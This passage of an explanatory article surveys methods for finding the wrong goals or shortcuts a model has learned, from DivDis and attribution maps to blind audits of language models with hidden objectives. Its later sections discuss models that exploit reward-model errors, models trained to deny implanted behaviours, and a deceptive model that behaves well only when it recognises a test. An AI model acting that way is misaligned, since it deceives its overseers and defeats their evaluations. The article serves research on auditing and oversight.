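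Few developers would think to check image height, but it could matter if, for example, a cancer clinic and a general clinic used different cameras. The same article describes a skin-cancer model that gave 40% more false positives when a clinician had marked the skin.

A high score means that a model could use the attribute, but it doesn't show that the model will use it or that doing so would be wrong. Tumour size might score high on both measures, for example, and doctors would want the model to use it. The audit also covers only attributes that someone recorded. If no one noted which photographs contain rulers, rulers won't appear in the ranking.

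### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to have training itself propose the hypotheses. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. All the heads must fit the labelled training data, but the method also pushes them to differ on new, unlabelled inputs. The quantity it minimizes is

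$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $f_i$. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, or how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. The third stops a head from giving every new input the same label. The second term penalizes exact opposites as well as exact copies, because mutual information is equally high for both. If the loss simply rewarded disagreement, a head could predict the opposite of what the background suggests. It would then disagree with a background classifier on every new image while using the same feature.

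If the unlabelled images include cows on sand and camels on grass, one head can learn to classify by animal and the other by background. The method then finds the images on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. The method keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted every training label. With two heads and 16 labels from a person, DivDis scored 82.4% in the worst group. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8% when combined in the usual way and only 36.0% when the labels were used to choose between them, probably because both had learned the background. With just 4 labels, DivDis did better than two other methods that trained on 128 labelled examples from the new distribution.

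DivDis was less successful on the usual version of the celebrity faces dataset, where the correlation has exceptions. It scored 55.0% in the worst group, while a rival method scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

The method can separate two features only if the unlabelled data includes examples where they don't occur together. If every cow in the new images is also on grass, training won't push the heads to use different features. If neither head has learned the intended rule, a person can only choose the less bad of the two.

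Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents, in a method they call concept extrapolation. Their agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards. An algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and picked the coin function. The agent then trained on the new levels, using that function as its reward.

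| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Agent with the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result more than a fourfold improvement because they count only the gain over the simple program. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary and most of the evidence comes from the company that owns it, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Even so, one choice between two images corrected the goal in many levels where the ordinary agent ran past the coin.

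Asking people to check the inputs on which the heads disagree can take a lot of their time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 new inputs separate the intended rule from a proxy, and the heads disagree on all 10. If they also disagree on 2% of the rest for trivial reasons, such as blurred pictures, a person has to look at about 210 inputs to find the 10 that matter. Out-of-distribution alarms have the same problem, but here the training method makes it worse by rewarding the heads for disagreeing. When a developer only has to choose a head once, people need to provide only a few labels. If a deployed system stopped at every disagreement, people would have to keep checking inputs for as long as it was in use, and reviewers who saw 20 false alarms for each real one might stop looking carefully.

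An agent can pursue both candidate goals instead of asking a person to choose one. One of Armstrong and colleagues' agents did this, and the share of levels in which it got the coin was 6 percentage points lower than for the agent whose goal a person had chosen.

### Looking inside the network

An attribution map shows which parts of an input most affected a model's answer. In the method's best-known success, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised horses (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). Their maps divide the classifier's final score among the pixels by working backwards through the calculation. For many horse pictures, much of the score came from a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer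 recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it answered "horse".

The map led the researchers to a hypothesis that no one had listed, and they tested it with the edits. They also grouped similar maps automatically, so that a person could look at a few examples of each strategy instead of studying thousands of maps one by one.

A copyright tag is easy to recognise as irrelevant once a map highlights it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on images with artificial shortcuts and confirmed that the models relied on them. They then tried attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation, one based on human-defined concepts and one that lists the most influential training examples. These were ineffective when the user didn't already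 know the shortcut, especially for shortcuts like a blurred background, which has no location for a map to highlight. Attribution maps also sometimes made a model appear to rely on a shortcut when it didn't.

Researchers can also change a network's internal signals directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, which often went to the top right corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Eleven of the network's internal channels still tracked the position of the cheese, so the network had learned about more than the corner. By changing the activity in those channels, the researchers could make the mouse head for squares they chose, though not reliably for every square.

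They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. If so, it is more useful to ask when the mouse goes for the corner and when it goes for the cheese than to ask which one it pursues. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied did not seem to represent the coin internally. Looking inside a network can reveal a feature that it uses only partly or not at all, but only if the network has learned that feature.

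### Blind audits of language models

To test whether such methods work on language models, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they know and the auditors don't. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) made one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

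Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal signals into many features that are easier to interpret.

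This result is encouraging for audits by people with full access, but the task was easier than a natural case. The training data contained documents that described the errors, so a team could find the objective by searching for it. If a model picked up a proxy from an accidental correlation, its training data would contain no such description. The auditors also knew there was something to find.

One audit of one model can't establish which methods work best. *AuditBench*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to the user. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent, rather than human teams, then investigated each model with different sets of tools.

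Some tools that worked well when tested alone didn't help the agent find more hidden behaviours. It did best with tools that only required talking to the model, particularly those that used another language model to write many varied prompts. In the earlier audit, by contrast, the team that could only talk to the model failed. The results may differ because an automated agent may be worse than human experts at interpreting internal signals, and a specific habit may be easier to provoke in conversation than a general aim.

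The agent's success also depended on how researchers implanted the behaviour. It found the behaviour more easily in models trained on documents about it than in models trained on examples of it. A natural proxy is more like the second case, because a model learns it from examples and not from a description.

### When a model can recognize a test

The calculation with CoinRun levels assumed that the agent can't tell from the moved coin that it is being tested. This is reasonable for a small game-playing network, which has no concept of a test, but a language model may recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared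 with 92% for a human comparison group and 50% for random guessing.

Recognizing a test needn't change how a model behaves, but a model with deceptive aims would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognized one. Suppose a model with the intended goal passes a test with probability 0.9, and a model with a harmful goal passes with probability 0.1 if it doesn't realise that it is a test. Two passes then give odds of 81:1 in favour of the intended goal. Now suppose the harmful model recognizes 90% of tests and in those behaves exactly as the other model would. Its chance of passing rises to

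$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

Each pass now multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.82, or about 1.10, so it would take 48 passes to reach 81:1. If the harmful model recognizes every test, the factor is 1 and passes leave the odds unchanged, as the 10,000 ordinary levels did.

Even 48 passes may be too few, because the calculation assumes that recognition in one test is independent of recognition in the others. Tests written by the same team may all contain the same clue, and a model that noticed it in one test would notice it in all of them.

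Harmful behaviour in a test is evidence against a model whether or not the model suspected a test, although a model that takes the situation for a game might act differently when the consequences are real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret if the model may have suspected a test, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would produce the same results.

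Developers can make tests harder to recognize, for example by building them from records of real use. This works less well for the situations that matter most. A developer can't give a model a real chance to disable its own monitoring just to see what it does, and a capable model might infer that any such chance is probably staged.

Evidence from inside the model could help, because a signal that tracks whether the model represents its situation as a test might be visible even when its behaviour is faultless. Researchers could suppress that signal and see whether the behaviour changes. But they would need to know that they had found the right signal and removed all of it, and they have mostly checked such methods on models in which they had planted the hidden aims themselves.
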